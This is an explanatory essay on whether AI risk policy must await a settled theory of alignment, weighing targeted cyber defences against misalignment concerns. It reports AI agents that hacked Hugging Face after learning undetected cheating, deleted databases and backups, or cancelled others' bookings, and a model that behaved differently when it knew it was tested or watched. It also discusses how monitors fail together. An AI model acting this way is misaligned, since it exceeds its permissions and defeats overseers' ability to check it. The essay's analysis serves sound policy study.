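# Whether AI risk policy must wait for a settled theory of alignment

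## What the dispute is about

AI risk policy is the set of laws, budgets and company rules meant to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does. For example, AI models have become good at finding flaws in software, so a government can pay for faster repairs and limit who may use a model's strongest hacking functions. Its advisers all accept that hacking does damage, but they disagree about whether a more capable AI could one day escape human control. Some of them want an answer to that before the government commits itself. The dispute is about whether the government needs that answer, and for which decisions.

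Britain went ahead with the repair half of this decision in October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced on 12 October that three ministers would lead the use of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers do. A central monitoring service had already helped cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Two pilots helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that the budget later that month added £70 million for a centre that will use AI to hunt for critical vulnerabilities and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". The White House had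 launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July to share and patch flaws that AI discovers, as Hale reported in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026).

Both governments acted without waiting for researchers to agree on whether AI might escape control. In the same speech, Narayan also promised amendments to a cyber security bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks.

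### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A system whose aims or behaviour don't match is misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on over 100 experts, gives a small example. Researchers trained an agent, which is an AI that carries out many steps with little human direction, to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, having learned a goal the researchers did not intend.

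Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control very costly or impossible to regain. For example, an agent might copy itself to servers in several countries and keep running after its developer tries to shut it down. People also use "loss-of-control incident" for cases where the damage stayed contained, as when models hacked outside organisations during tests in 2026. Despite the shared name, a contained incident may or may not be a step towards the severe kind.

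Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a case from February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly used stolen credentials to break into devices whose owners had weak passwords and no second login check.

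A risk pathway is a specific chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm. For example, a model finds a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software, a criminal group uses the flaw to enter the network and encrypts the patient records, and the hospital cancels operations. A targeted policy addresses a named pathway, for example by funding repairs to the remote-access software within days. A cap on the computing power that any developer may use to train a model is not targeted, because it affects AI development as a whole.

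### Three meanings of "settled"

People who call alignment unsettled can mean quite different things. Some mean that no method reliably produces aligned systems. Bengio and colleagues agree, writing that alignment in general "remains an open scientific problem".

Others mean that no existing theory can predict, before a model is deployed, whether it will be misaligned and how badly. A basic obstacle is that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes this gap. In practice, alignment research therefore deals with behaviour rather than goals. The same document describes assessing loss-of-control risk as much more a predictive pursuit than an empirical science, although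 experiments on particular behaviours, such as resistance to shutdown, have made it more concrete.

And some people mean only that experts have not agreed on how likely a disaster is.

A settled theory of alignment, in the full sense, would be a tested and widely accepted account of when AI systems will be misaligned, how dangerous that is and what prevents it. Nobody has one, and its parts could arrive separately. Engineers built working steam engines long before physicists had thermodynamics, and a developer might likewise find a training method that works without anyone knowing why. A good predictive theory might show that misalignment is common without explaining how to prevent it. Experts could also agree that the probability of disaster is low and be wrong. A policy that waits for "the science" could therefore be waiting for any of these parts.

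### What a policy would need a theory for

The decisions that would be blocked if nobody produced a settled theory of alignment for ten years depend on what the theory is needed for. A theory could serve four purposes in policy: justifying acting at all, helping to design the measure, showing whether the measure is enough, and ranking it against other uses of the same money or political effort. This division is a way to sort the arguments, not an established taxonomy. It is useful because the patching decision needs a theory of alignment for some of these purposes but not for others.

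Reducing exploitable flaws is easy to justify because the attackers in GAO's examples are people who meant to do harm. But not every cyber measure is a good one. Faster patching, for example, would probably have done little against the February attacker, who relied on stolen credentials. Correcting that kind of mistake requires facts about passwords and networks, and a theory of alignment would add nothing to them.

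The two measures differ in design. The hard choice in patching is what to fix first. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, who works on vulnerability management at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in October that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". He told agencies to focus their limited effort on systems that face the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Officials can establish exposure and exploitability whatever they believe about alignment, because both are facts about software.

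A rule that only approved customers may use a model's hacking functions assumes that the danger is a bad customer. If the model might act on an aim nobody gave it, approving the customer doesn't help much, and the designer has to restrict what the model can reach and monitor what it does. Researchers use the term AI control for such outside safeguards, which limit what a model can do whatever its aims. A designer can choose them on suspicion of misalignment alone, but nobody will build them unless someone takes that suspicion seriously.

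Whether the measures are enough depends on what they are meant to achieve. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts found the US government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown but granted that it could help organisations prioritise their patching. Experts can judge that from what they know about software and the organisations that run it. It would be a much stronger claim to say that patching and access limits had dealt with the danger from AI as such. That claim depends on whether future systems will attempt intrusions unprompted and whether they will need a software flaw to do harm, so the lack of a settled theory of alignment matters here.

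Ranking has the same problem. Suppose faster repair costs C and prevents expected harm M from human attackers. It also prevents expected harm pL from AI systems that act on their own, where p is the probability that such systems arise and L is the harm that repair would then prevent. If M alone is larger than C, repair is worth funding at every value of p, provided that L is not negative (meaning that repair doesn't itself make matters worse). Now suppose a measure that helps only against loss of control, such as alignment research, costs the same and has an expected benefit of pK, with K larger than L. It beats repair only when p exceeds M/(K − L). Two advisers whose estimates of p differ by a factor of a hundred can therefore agree that repair is worth funding but disagree about what to fund first.

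The British budget involves a choice of this kind. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports £130 million for the vulnerability centre and the cyber shield, and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release. The institute's work is also relevant to misuse, so the two sums don't correspond exactly to the two dangers. Still, someone who thinks loss of control is likely would want to know why the institute didn't get several times as much as the centre and the shield.

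### How far experts disagree, and over what

The disagreement about p is wide. Some experts regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, Bengio and colleagues write, and others regard outcomes of that kind as implausible. They trace the split to three questions about the future:

1. Will AI systems develop the capabilities to undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans?
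2. Will they have a propensity to use those capabilities against what people intend?
3. Will people deploy them where they have the access and permissions to do serious harm?

A loss of control requires a yes to all three questions, so sceptics can hold quite different positions. One may think the capabilities will never come, while another may expect them to come but trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. There was less disagreement about existing systems. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that these systems could not bring about a loss of control. Casper and Mindermann repeated that judgement in July 2026, but added that there were now credible fears among scientists that some AI systems might soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species.

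Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two broad viewpoints, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which suggests that worry is not confined to one camp. Many respondents were unfamiliar with specific ideas from AI safety research, so part of the disagreement may come from not knowing the arguments. The sample is small, and the survey predates the incidents of 2026.

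*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, first released December 2025, revised September 2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, to find where opposing arguments diverge. The study used language models to break each guest's opinions into reasoning chains, each consisting of a conclusion and the premises that support it. Each premise is a definition, a claim of current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. Two models did every task independently, and a third compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains against the source. They found no invented content, and neither had reservations about 196 of the chains.

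On existential risk there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired every optimist's chain with every pessimist's, dropped the pairs in which both belonged to the same person, and had 9,182 left. In 82% of these the conclusions contradicted each other. The models then looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. If people fell out over whatever they happened to talk about, each type of premise would supply the same share of root disagreements as of premises overall. It doesn't:

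| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is optimistic about the technology, argued that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that people's own AI assistants will block AI attacks much as spam filters block spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because someone would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a failure.

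One objection is that podcast guests leave their values unspoken, so a method based on transcripts will miss clashes of value. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models also reconstruct unstated premises, which account for 42.5% of the value judgements in the data. They add that an earlier project, in which opposing experts debated each other for months, also found disagreement mainly about causes and predictions. The reply is reasonable, though a reconstructed premise is still a language model's guess at what a speaker meant. Guests on one podcast are also not a representative sample of the field, so the finding is best read as a description of the public argument.

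If the map is roughly right, the two sides mostly disagree about forecasts for systems that do not yet exist. Researchers can establish facts about today's models quickly, but they can test these forecasts only as developers build the systems, so waiting for an answer may leave no time to prepare. Patching fits LeCun's picture of attack and countermeasure very well. Someone with Yampolskiy's view can also support it, for the sake of the hospitals, but will deny that it is anywhere near enough.

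### Losing control without an AI gaining it

All of this assumes that losing control means losing control of an AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that starting point. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control, a person or institution must be able to choose and revise goals, and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs its plans, and its parts must not work against each other.

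On this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite a December 2025 outage in which an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment behind an Amazon cloud service, taking it down for over 13 hours. They also point to courts facing AI-generated evidence that is easy to fake and hard to check, and to journals receiving more machine-written submissions than their reviewers can handle. Such a court has lost some of its ability to do its work, and recognizing this doesn't require knowing the AI's goals.

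The definition is so broad that it also covers an airline chatbot that promised discounts against company policy. We can therefore infer little about the odds of extinction from the fact that such losses of control already happen. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. Their three questions concern the active kind.

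The broad definition adds a class of serious harms that a government can describe and prepare for without any account of a model's aims. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for three days keeps control of its patients' care whether a criminal, a faulty update or a misaligned agent took the network down. Chin and colleagues go further and suggest that humanity might keep control of what it cares about even without direct control over AI systems. This revives the old disagreement, because a capable enough misaligned system could be a disturbance that no institution can absorb. Chin and colleagues allow for that extreme case, and how much weight to give it depends on the same forecasts that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about.

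## The case for acting on each danger separately

A government that cannot settle those forecasts can still list the harms it already understands and defend against each one. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have argued for this in detail, beginning with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. They expect AI to do the same and to remain a tool that people can control. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they applied this view in September 2026 to the year's loss-of-control incidents. They wrote that the best approach to AI safety is to "identify the risks and address those ...".

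Kapoor and Narayanan think AI safety researchers tend to treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because they assume it would lead to an endless list of dangers. The pair believe people can address these dangers one at a time. They consider cyberattack one urgent danger, because agents can carry it out on their own, and they want similar investment in defences against biological and military risks.

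### Why the main defences lie outside the model

Proponents of acting on each danger separately usually cite phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password. The attacker might use AI to read social media profiles, pick out employees who reveal a lot about themselves, and write each of them a convincing email. Any of these tasks could be legitimate work. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because only the attacker's code links the steps. Training the model to refuse would deny the attacker his email but also deny marketers a useful tool. Giving the model far more information about its users might help it judge their motives, but it would also create a new store of personal data for someone to steal.

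Narayanan and Kapoor would stop a phishing attack after the email is sent. Filters can spot suspicious messages, browsers can warn about malicious websites, operating systems can block unauthorised access, and companies can train their staff. Engineers developed these defences over decades against human attackers, and most work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

The September essay goes further and claims that neither alignment nor AI control helps against malicious users. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend control for agents run by people who mean no harm, such as ordinary businesses and the AI developers themselves. For those agents, they want better control methods, usable tools built from existing methods, and changes in how companies are run so that staff use them.

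The claim about malicious users is clearly right for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter them. An attacker can train away the refusals and run the model unmonitored. The claim is too strong for a model that a company hosts on its own servers, because the company can monitor accounts and close suspicious ones. In 2025 the two authors granted that alignment creates some friction for casual attackers. This may be enough to stop someone like the low-skilled intruder in GAO's February case, who relied on commercial AI services. But an attacker needs only one capable model without such barriers, so a hospital needs its own defences however well any particular developer behaves.

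### AI as an amplifier

In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (AI as Normal Technology, October 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI an amplifier of existing systemic risks. For example, a terrorist who learns a biological weapons technique from a chatbot still has to obtain materials and equipment, and controls on those work just as well against someone who learned it from a website. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object to recasting the danger as an "AI safety" problem that developers should solve through alignment.

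They agree with the AI safety movement that governments spend far too little on catastrophic risks. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, most of which governments never carried out. The authors argue that cybersecurity is in a worse state because its practitioners have no tradition of modelling catastrophic losses. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks.

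Biologists have understood for well over a century how infections spread, and governments still didn't pay to prepare for them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the root cause is political, because voters reward spending on relief but not on preparedness. A settled theory of alignment would not change what voters reward.

The amplifier view, however, gives officials little guidance on how much defence is enough. A hospital network that can hold off ten skilled groups may fail against ten thousand unskilled ones with good tools, so officials need to know how far AI multiplies the threat. That is mostly a question about capabilities and attackers, which they can study without a theory of alignment. The view fits less well when an AI system acts on an aim that nobody gave it, because then there may be no human threat to amplify. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that hardened infrastructure would protect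 against such a system too. It would help, but whether it would be enough depends on what the system can do.

### Resilience

Resilience is a society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy on it, drawing on Marchant and Stevens, who compare it with three other ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution both require officials to identify dangers before anyone deploys the technology, which is hard with something as general as AI. Liability makes companies pay after harm occurs, but courts may struggle to establish what caused it. Resilience means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody has predicted in detail. For example, a leak of a powerful model's parameters does less harm if hospitals have already fixed the security flaws in their software.

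The authors sort resilience measures into four groups. By their own account, one of the groups could backfire if AI becomes a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, that its makers struggle to control:

| Group of measures | Examples | If a superintelligence proves hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
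| Building capacity | Research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules | Still useful |
| Defending against identified risks | Early warning systems, AI tools for software defenders, whistleblower protection | Still useful |
| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Open model releases, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Might make control harder |

They hope people with very different beliefs can agree on everything but the last row, and there is some sign that this is possible. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but adds that their policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow down one's own defences.

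The last row, on open model releases, is more awkward. Narayanan and Kapoor ask policymakers to prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own description, open releases fail that test. They still recommend pursuing such releases cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

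Their reason is that they think the alternative, nonproliferation, is worse. Nonproliferation means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They argue that it would be impossible to enforce without draconian surveillance and would create single points of failure, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows let worms spread so widely in the 2000s. Someone who expects an uncontrollable superintelligence will accept those drawbacks. The paper acknowledges that the two sides can't compromise here, so the government's choice on open-weight models does depend on which side is right.

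### What Kapoor and Narayanan got wrong

In the September 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan list errors they made. They write that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise before release, while developers build and test models, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI progress is, which led them to underestimate how quickly AI could advance in fields such as cybersecurity.

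The corrections to the 2025 essay are substantial. The essay had said that the risks of AI arise primarily in deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were still being evaluated. It had also said that automated discovery of software flaws tends to favour defenders. By September 2026 its authors thought it plausible that more capable agents would upset the balance between attack and defence, and they called for urgent action without claiming to know that this would happen.

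These errors were about companies, capabilities and where to look, and none came from a mistaken theory of alignment. But a policy of addressing specific risks works only if someone identifies them in time, and here two careful observers missed one for more than a year.

They expect danger to grow gradually and visibly, and they take some comfort from how the incidents came to light. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in the record.

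### The argument from legitimacy

So far the case has been for building defences. Narayanan and Kapoor also have an argument against restricting AI development on the strength of extinction forecasts, which they set out in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). It runs as follows:

1. In a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that a reasonable person could reject.
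2. Some proposed policies, such as limits on open model releases, do restrict freedom, and their costs fall heavily on particular people and companies. Advocates justify them by a high probability that AI will cause human extinction.
3. No validated method produces that probability, so a reasonable person can reject it.
4. Governments should therefore not base costly restrictions on it.

Most of the essay defends the third step. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no comparable cases of extinction by AI. The substitutes people suggest, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. A forecaster can also use a reliable model, but nobody has one for AI. Astronomers have one for large asteroids, whose risk they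 estimate by counting thousands of small impacts and extrapolating with physics.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rely on personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

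Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters to explain why a good record on other questions can't show whom to trust. One always reports the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% for an event whose real chance is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. For a floor of ε, the expected gap between their scores under the logarithmic scoring rule (which penalizes confident errors severely) is of order ε², and the number of forecasts needed to detect it grows as 1/ε⁴. With ε at 0.01, it takes about a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster is 95% likely to have the higher score.

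The number is so large partly because the two in the example answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the noise would cancel and the number required would grow only as 1/ε². A rough calculation then gives about a hundred thousand forecasts, of which about a thousand would concern events with a true chance below 1%. But nobody can assemble a thousand resolved questions that resemble human extinction, so the conclusion still holds.

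When they reposted the essay on AI as Normal Technology in October 2026, they wrote that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. By then the estimates were front-page news. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had estimated a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television.

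### Whether an unreliable estimate supports inaction

The risk could be high even if estimates of it are unreliable, as Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on the essay when the newsletter was called AI Snake Oil. He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Their claim is also a forecast about extinction, and it has no better method behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepted this and asked whether policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high.

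The essay is lopsided in another way. It gives several reasons why forecasters may guess too high, such as that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. It omits the reasons they may guess too low, on the ground that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

A second reply is that a government that declines to act is also relying on a probability. Suppose a restriction would cost $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. On expected cost alone, the restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one in a thousand, so a government that rejects it on those grounds is assuming a smaller reduction. To pay for itself, the restriction would have to remove about a quarter of the risk if the median superforecaster's estimate of that risk is right, or about a thirtieth if the median AI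 expert's is.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation because nobody knows how much a restriction lowers the risk, or whether it lowers it at all. They would add that the state must justify using its power, but not leaving people alone. This is a fair objection to the arithmetic, but it overlooks the people whom a developer puts at risk, who could reasonably reject being exposed to a danger that nobody can show to be small. Liberal states require the builder of a nuclear reactor to show that it is safe, rather than waiting for the neighbours to prove that it isn't. People disagree about which side should carry the burden of proof for AI, and the principle of legitimacy alone can't settle that.

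The 2025 essay gives another reason to treat extinction differently. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes that anyone can define such a category and then give it low priority.

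The asteroid case partly supports that objection, since astronomers responded to the 2% by measuring again. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to pay for research that reduces the uncertainty, so the dispute is largely about what to do in the meantime. Astronomers had years to measure before any impact, but researchers can fully test claims about a very advanced AI only once someone has built it or something close to it.

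The legitimacy argument therefore defeats attempts to justify a heavy restriction solely by citing a probability of extinction. It doesn't show that the risk is small. It also has little force against measures that restrict almost nobody, such as repairing hospital software, or against restrictions that officials can justify by pointing to a harm that has already happened.

### Whether "misalignment" is a coherent idea

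A more drastic way to keep alignment out of policy is to deny that the concept makes sense. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 Breakthrough Journal article by two writers with a background in environmental debates, takes this approach. ("p(Doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster.) The article notes that people call a model misaligned when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon, and also when it breaks an instruction by hacking a website to find an answer. It concludes that the concept is incoherent because both obeying and disobeying count as misalignment.

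The two cases have something in common, though. An accountant can be guilty of misconduct for forging records at a client's request or for leaking records he was told to keep private. Either way, he falls short of what someone was entitled to expect of him. Alignment likewise depends on whose intentions are in question. The model that helps with a bioweapon does what its user wants and its developer tried to prevent, and the resulting harm is usually called misuse, whereas the model that hacks the website does what neither of them wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share much of the Breakthrough writers' outlook, make the same distinction, saying that a case of misalignment involves no user with bad intentions.

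The distinction also applies to everyday cases. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Nobody had bad intentions in either case, so checking the customers would not have prevented the harm, but limiting what the agents could delete or cancel might have. Without the distinction, a policymaker would find it harder to choose the right safeguard.

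The Breakthrough writers reject the idea of misalignment, but their own account of the Hugging Face intrusion relies on it. They explain that training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating, so the agents learned tactics that the people supervising them had not intended. This is misalignment, and it requires no consciousness or will in the machine.

Their better objection is that alignment seems to presume a single human will, while people disagree about almost everything, including whether machines should kill, and armies are already building autonomous weapons to do so. Defining alignment by the intentions of developers and users avoids this problem, but an aligned system can then still do terrible things for the person it serves. This supports the case for separate defences, because even perfect alignment would not prevent misuse.

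They also reject extinction as the standard for policy. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out human extinction by nuclear war because the world doesn't have enough usable warheads. Such a war would still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, so a government has strong reason to prevent it, whatever it concludes about extinction.

### Danger without general intelligence

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* responds to sceptics who dismiss AI risk because they doubt that anyone will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost everything a person can. It argues that a malicious expert needs only a model with strong biological skills to develop a new weapon, and that damaging cyberattacks at scale don't require general intelligence either. AI progress so far has been uneven, with superhuman results in some fields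 and poor ones in others, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underplayed this unevenness. If it continues, the first society-wide harms will probably come from systems that excel at one dangerous thing and are mediocre at the rest.

By this argument, the case for cyber and biological defences doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive, which is also unsettled. The argument doesn't extend to every danger. Transformer concedes that loss of control depends on AGI. That may be true of severe loss of control, but the contained incidents of 2026 happened without expert agreement that AGI had arrived.

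### What these arguments leave for a theory to do

These arguments show that two of the four uses of a theory, justifying a measure and designing it, are unnecessary for defences against misuse, as in the patching example. A company needs only to suspect misalignment to restrict the agents it runs itself.

Whether such measures are enough remains open. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that AI control can keep pace with more capable agents if companies invest in it and policymakers push them to. The AI Futures Project says control is not enough without alignment. Both are predicting how future models will behave under restraint, which is part of what a settled theory would explain.

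Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the same forecast when they rank measures, expecting an extra dollar to do more good in control than in alignment research. That may be right for today's agents, whose developers neglected precautions they already knew about, but it would be wrong if agents learned to get around every restraint people could devise.

The legitimacy argument makes a theory more important for restrictions on AI development as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor object that extinction forecasts are based on neither comparable cases nor a reliable model, and a settled theory of alignment would supply much of that model. Someone who accepts their argument should fund repairs to hospital software today, but should refuse a cap on training that rests only on the fear of extinction until a theory, or equally strong evidence, can justify it.

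## The case that alignment cannot be set aside

Hardly anyone seems to think hospitals should put off repairing their software until researchers understand alignment. People who put alignment at the centre of AI policy, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would fund the repairs too. In June 2026 his company proposed mandatory outside tests of the most capable models for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The proposal also included investment in society's ability to withstand cyber and biological attacks. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

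These writers deny that such measures are enough, and some also deny that they should come first. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that the main goal should be to prevent the development of AI that threatens human existence "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely". Lifland would therefore delay such AI until there is something close to a settled theory of alignment, but he would have the government act before then because he sees the lack of a theory as the reason to act.

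### Dangers that nobody has listed

A government that defends against each danger separately needs a list of dangers, and a capable misaligned system could do something that isn't on it. Suppose a company's network has ten ways in. A break-in through any of the first nine would cost the company $100 million, and one through the tenth, which nobody at the company knows about, would cost $90 million. Criminals mostly use familiar methods, so 99% of attacks come through the first nine. If the company closes those nine and the criminals who fail go elsewhere, its average loss per attempted attack falls from $99.9 million to $0.9 million. But an attacker that keeps searching until it finds the tenth way in still does $90 million of damage, so closing the other nine reduces the worst loss from such an attacker by only 10%.

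Skilled human attackers search like this too, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a very capable AI might find routes that no person has thought of, and an agent that already runs a company's network doesn't need to break in.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Criminals have built botnets for decades, often from devices with weak passwords or old software. The earliest harm that Amodei fears would therefore follow a known pathway, and fixing these weaknesses would make it harder to carry out.

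Something similar may be true of biology. Noah Smith, who published Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* on his blog, fears that AI will design viruses that kill most people on Earth. He writes in his introduction that it may be "a secondary question" whether a doomsday cult or a rogue agent releases them. If he is right, better laboratory security is worth having in either case. So much of the harm of the next few years may come through known pathways, even when the attacker is an AI. That is a good reason to defend those pathways now, but officials can learn little from it about a later system that can invent new ones.

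Another reply is that every attacker, however clever, must pass through a finite set of physical and digital systems. A botnet needs computers to run on, and somebody or something has to make a virus out of physical materials. A defender can therefore have only a few places to guard even when the number of possible routes is huge. For example, an attack with ten stages and ten options at each stage has ten billion possible routes, but a defender can block them all by guarding the ten options at any one stage.

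This works only if the guards hold and there is no eleventh option that the defender has missed. Some stages also have too many options to guard, such as the billions of devices connected to the internet or the employees an attacker might persuade or pay. The reply is therefore strongest where attackers depend on something scarce, and it weakens as AI systems get better at finding substitutes.

The AI Futures Project uses the same reasoning but would put the safeguards at an earlier stage. In *AI 2040*, a scenario it published as a recommendation, the United States and China slow AI development by controlling the chips it needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains that chips are a good place to start because few companies can design them, few factories can make them, and most existing ones sit in data centres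 too big to hide. The project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of the chips. Chips are much easier to guard than the world's hospitals, but guarding them restricts AI development as a whole, which Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

### Defences that fail together

LeCun expects people's AI assistants to block AI attacks. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, similarly wants aligned AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world.

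An AI that guards against a dangerous AI may have the same fault. If developers train both with similar methods, a mistake in those methods could make both misaligned, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose each of two AI monitors misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one dangerous action in 10,000. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects both, they will both miss about one in 200, and a third monitor of the same kind will hardly help.

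Developers have already seen two of their safety checks weaken together. One is watching how a model behaves in tests, and the other is reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that when outside researchers tested OpenAI's Astra model, around half the time it could tell that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Both checks lose value if a model behaves differently when watched, so one is a poor backup for the other. These results don't show that Astra had dangerous aims, but the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

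One remedy is to use different kinds of safeguards. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AIs from other companies and countries monitor each system and report anything suspicious to people. The data centres' outside connections are also so slow that an AI would need decades to copy out its own parameters. Unlike the monitoring, this limit works whatever an AI's goals are. Even so, Alexander writes that none of these precautions would control a true superintelligence.

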